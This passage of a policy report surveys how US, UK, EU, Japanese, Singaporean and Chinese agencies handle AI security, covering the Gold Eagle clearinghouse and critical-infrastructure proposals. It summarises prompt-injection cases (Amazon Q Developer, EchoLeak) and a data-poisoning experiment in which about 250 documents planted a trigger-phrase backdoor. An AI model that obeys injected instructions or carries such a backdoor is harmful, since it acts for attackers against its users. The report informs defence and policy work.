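The order also directed the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days, with help from the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director. The White House announced it as Gold Eagle on 14 July, and officials said it was already operating.

The clearinghouse is a response to the large number of flaws that AI tools now find in ordinary software. Suppose one company's model finds a flaw in scheduling software that many hospitals use, and a government scan finds the same flaw a day later. Both findings go to Gold Eagle, where staff recognise the duplicate and confirm that the flaw is real. Engineers from government and industry then decide how urgent it is and work on a fix with the software's maker. The hospitals should then receive a tested patch, with a warning to install it, before criminals learn of the flaw.

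According to Mayer Brown's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), AI companies supply models to search for flaws, software companies write patches, and infrastructure operators install them. Open-source software providers also take part, according to The Record. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC, helped build the intake platform. The hub that passes on findings has the same full name as the system CERT/CC uses for its own cases, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment.

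Much less is public about what the programme has found. At the launch, administrators were still working out how to send findings to the people who need them without leaks. SecurityWeek noted that the government hadn't disclosed which companies were taking part, which models they were using or how officials ranked vulnerabilities. Mayer Brown adds that outsiders don't know how long findings will stay secret, or whether a software company may tell its customers about a flaw the programme found. A hospital outside the programme could therefore remain exposed to a flaw that participants already know about.

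Gold Eagle also depends on Congress continuing to renew the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. A senior official told reporters that without the law the project would be "fundamentally challenged".

### Whether Gold Eagle covers attacks on AI

The order does not define "software vulnerabilities". Scanning, validation and patching suit flaws in code rather than jailbreaks or prompt injection, though an official could argue that a model is software and that its tendency to follow instructions from untrusted sources is a vulnerability.

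A July 2025 attack on Amazon Q Developer, an assistant that helps programmers write code, shows where the boundary probably lies. The attacker exploited a flaw in the assistant to insert malicious instructions into the official product. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) reports that the compromised version had 964,000 installations and that only a syntax error kept the instructions from running. Gold Eagle could have handled the flaw that let the attacker change the product, but it has no obvious way to handle an assistant that would obey the instructions once they were there.

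Gold Eagle's remit would likewise cover only part of EchoLeak. It includes the faulty link filter and the list of permitted addresses, which were ordinary software, but not Copilot's treatment of a stranger's email as instructions. Model extraction and data poisoning are even further outside the remit, since neither requires a software flaw.

Gold Eagle can therefore protect the programs around a model. This is useful because flaws in those programs often let a successful prompt injection do damage. Unless the administration publishes broader criteria, anyone who finds a new jailbreak should still report it to the developer or CERT/CC.

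### Making AI a critical infrastructure sector

The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) points out that no federal agency is responsible for studying new risks to data centres or leading a national response to attacks on them. In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit advocacy group, proposed making the whole AI industry a critical infrastructure sector. Critical infrastructure means systems so vital that their loss would debilitate national security, the economy or public health. According to Johnson, the group wants CISA to lead the new sector because the agency already manages eight of the existing 16 and works across departments.

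The group's definition is wide. It includes the companies that develop models, the data centres that run them, the makers of specialised chips and the platforms that deliver AI services. The president could make the designation in a national security memorandum, with several practical consequences:

- One agency would become the industry's main contact and could coordinate security standards.
- AI companies would have to report incidents under the critical infrastructure reporting act of 2022, once its final rule takes effect.
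- Intelligence agencies would assess threats to the sector and share what they lawfully could with companies.
- The government would identify the most important companies and give them priority for help.

Members of a sector can also get federal services, often free, including help with incidents and tailored threat intelligence. These could be valuable to a developer under attack from a foreign state. The insurer already belongs to the financial sector, so it would benefit only indirectly, if the new lead agency learned how an attack worked and shared the explanation.

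The main argument for a separate sector is that AI has unusual weaknesses that no regulator covers. Americans for Responsible Innovation lists poisoned training data, stolen weights, extraction and the industry's dependence on a few models, since compromising one could affect everything built on it. It contrasts AI with space systems and the bioeconomy, which the White House declined to designate as sectors in 2024 because other agencies already regulated space and officials considered the bioeconomy's risks too similar to those in other sectors.

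This comparison also supports the opponents' case. Officials also rejected a space sector because space systems were already part of so many other sectors that a separate one made little sense. The same is true of AI, as the group's own examples from hospitals, banks and power grids show.

Two former officials described practical problems to Johnson. Matt Hayden, who worked on infrastructure at the Department of Homeland Security, expects agencies to fight over responsibility, since Commerce and the Treasury have lately had more influence over AI policy than CISA. Bob Kolasky, who ran CISA's risk management centre, thinks CISA is well placed to lead but warned that the existing sectors are "all over the place" in how they function. He still expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to become critical infrastructure eventually.

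GAO, the auditor that works for Congress, examined the existing lead agencies' first assessments of AI risk and found gaps in how they identified risks and judged their severity. A new lead agency wouldn't necessarily do better, particularly one that has lost a third of its staff.

ANCHOR-CI, a programme the Department of Homeland Security introduced in July, offers a quicker alternative. It lets CISA call meetings about new threats at short notice and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. The government could use it to add the few leading developers to the information technology sector and see whether that helps before creating a seventeenth sector. Kolasky considers it an open question whether ANCHOR-CI will work better than the arrangements the administration scrapped in 2025. Still, trying it would require few resources, while a new sector might have little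 practical effect without more staff at CISA.

### Britain and the European Union

The UK separates testing from defence. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, studies and tests advanced models. Developers give it access voluntarily, and it can't stop them from releasing a model.

In October 2025 the institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute reported an experiment on data poisoning. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain trigger phrase appeared. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest.

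If the number of poisoned pages needed stays roughly constant as the training data grows, an attacker needs only a few hundred web pages, and anyone checking the data has to find them among billions. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. However, the experiment produced only gibberish, a harmless effect, and didn't establish that the same number would be enough for a subtler backdoor or for today's largest models.

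The NCSC handles the defensive side. It takes reports of serious cyber incidents, publishes alerts, and runs a free Early Warning service that notifies organisations of signs of malicious activity on their networks. That service could alert the insurer if one of its computers was contacting a known criminal server, but it wouldn't detect an assistant following instructions in an email. In November 2023 the NCSC and CISA published guidelines on building secure AI systems, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed, and the NCSC has since given blunter advice on prompt injection. The guidelines and advice aren't binding, because the NCSC isn't a regulator.

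The EU's AI Office has the strongest formal powers of the Western bodies. It can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models, require changes and, in serious cases, have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office's most concrete achievement on attacks is the code of practice it organised, which includes rules on stolen weights. The office doesn't monitor live traffic, and its powers over general-purpose models don't cover the insurer's choice of which files an assistant may open.

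ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, mostly advises. Its 2021 report *Securing Machine Learning Algorithms* matched threats such as poisoning and adversarial examples with countermeasures. ENISA launched a European vulnerability database in 2025 and helps receive manufacturers' reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its reporting system, like CISA's, was designed for products that can be patched.

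### Japan, Singapore and China

Japan set up its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within a government agency that promotes information technology. In September 2024 the institute published a guide to red-teaming, which explains how an organisation can plan and run attacks, including prompt injection, on its own AI system. An insurer could follow it without specialised knowledge of how models learn. The institute can't require anyone to use the guide, and reports of ordinary cyberattacks go to other organisations.

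Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published guidelines on securing AI systems and a longer companion guide in October 2024, and drafted an addition on AI agents a year later. The guidelines are voluntary, but the agency also enforces the Cybersecurity Act, which requires operators of critical infrastructure to report incidents and lets officials investigate them. If a prompt injection at a Singaporean bank counted as a cybersecurity incident, the agency could require the bank to answer questions, while CAISI or the British institute could only request answers.

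China combines more of these powers than the others. Its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, requires many generative AI services to undergo a security assessment and register before they open to the public. The checks largely concern forbidden content, including political content, so the state has its own reasons to care about jailbreaks.

China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, has also organised a public test of attacks on AI. In 2025 it invited 559 security researchers to probe 15 AI products from 10 Chinese companies. They found 281 vulnerabilities, of which 177 (63%) were specific to large language models and 104 were ordinary software flaws. An agency that accepted only ordinary software flaws would have missed most of them. The total can't be compared with the American success rates because it counts distinct weaknesses rather than how often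 each attack works.

### The five questions answered

The entries below describe each body's general role. Staff at a body that monitors networks or receives reports may still have no procedure for handling a jailbreak or a hidden instruction.

| Body | Tests models? | Watches live attacks? | Receives reports? | Issues warnings? | Can compel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | With willing companies | Partly, through intelligence on foreign attackers | From partners | Yes | Not private AI companies |
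| CAISI (US) | Yes | No | No general channel | Publishes test results | No |
| CISA (US) | Helps design a benchmark | On civilian federal networks | Yes | Yes | Civilian federal agencies |
| Super Intelligence Force (US) | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced | No known power |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Yes | No | No general channel | Publishes research | No |
| NCSC (UK) | Not its main role | Partly, on networks | Yes | Yes | No |
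| AI Office (EU) | Has the power to | No | Yes, from developers | Mainly guidance | Yes, developers of general-purpose models |
| ENISA (EU) | No | Mainly studies trends | Yes, on digital products | Yes | No |
| AI Safety Institute (Japan) | In joint exercises | No | No general channel | Mainly guidance | No |
| Cyber Security Agency (Singapore) | Not its main role | On critical infrastructure | Yes | Yes | Yes, over cyber incidents |
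| Cyberspace Administration and CNCERT (China) | Yes | On networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
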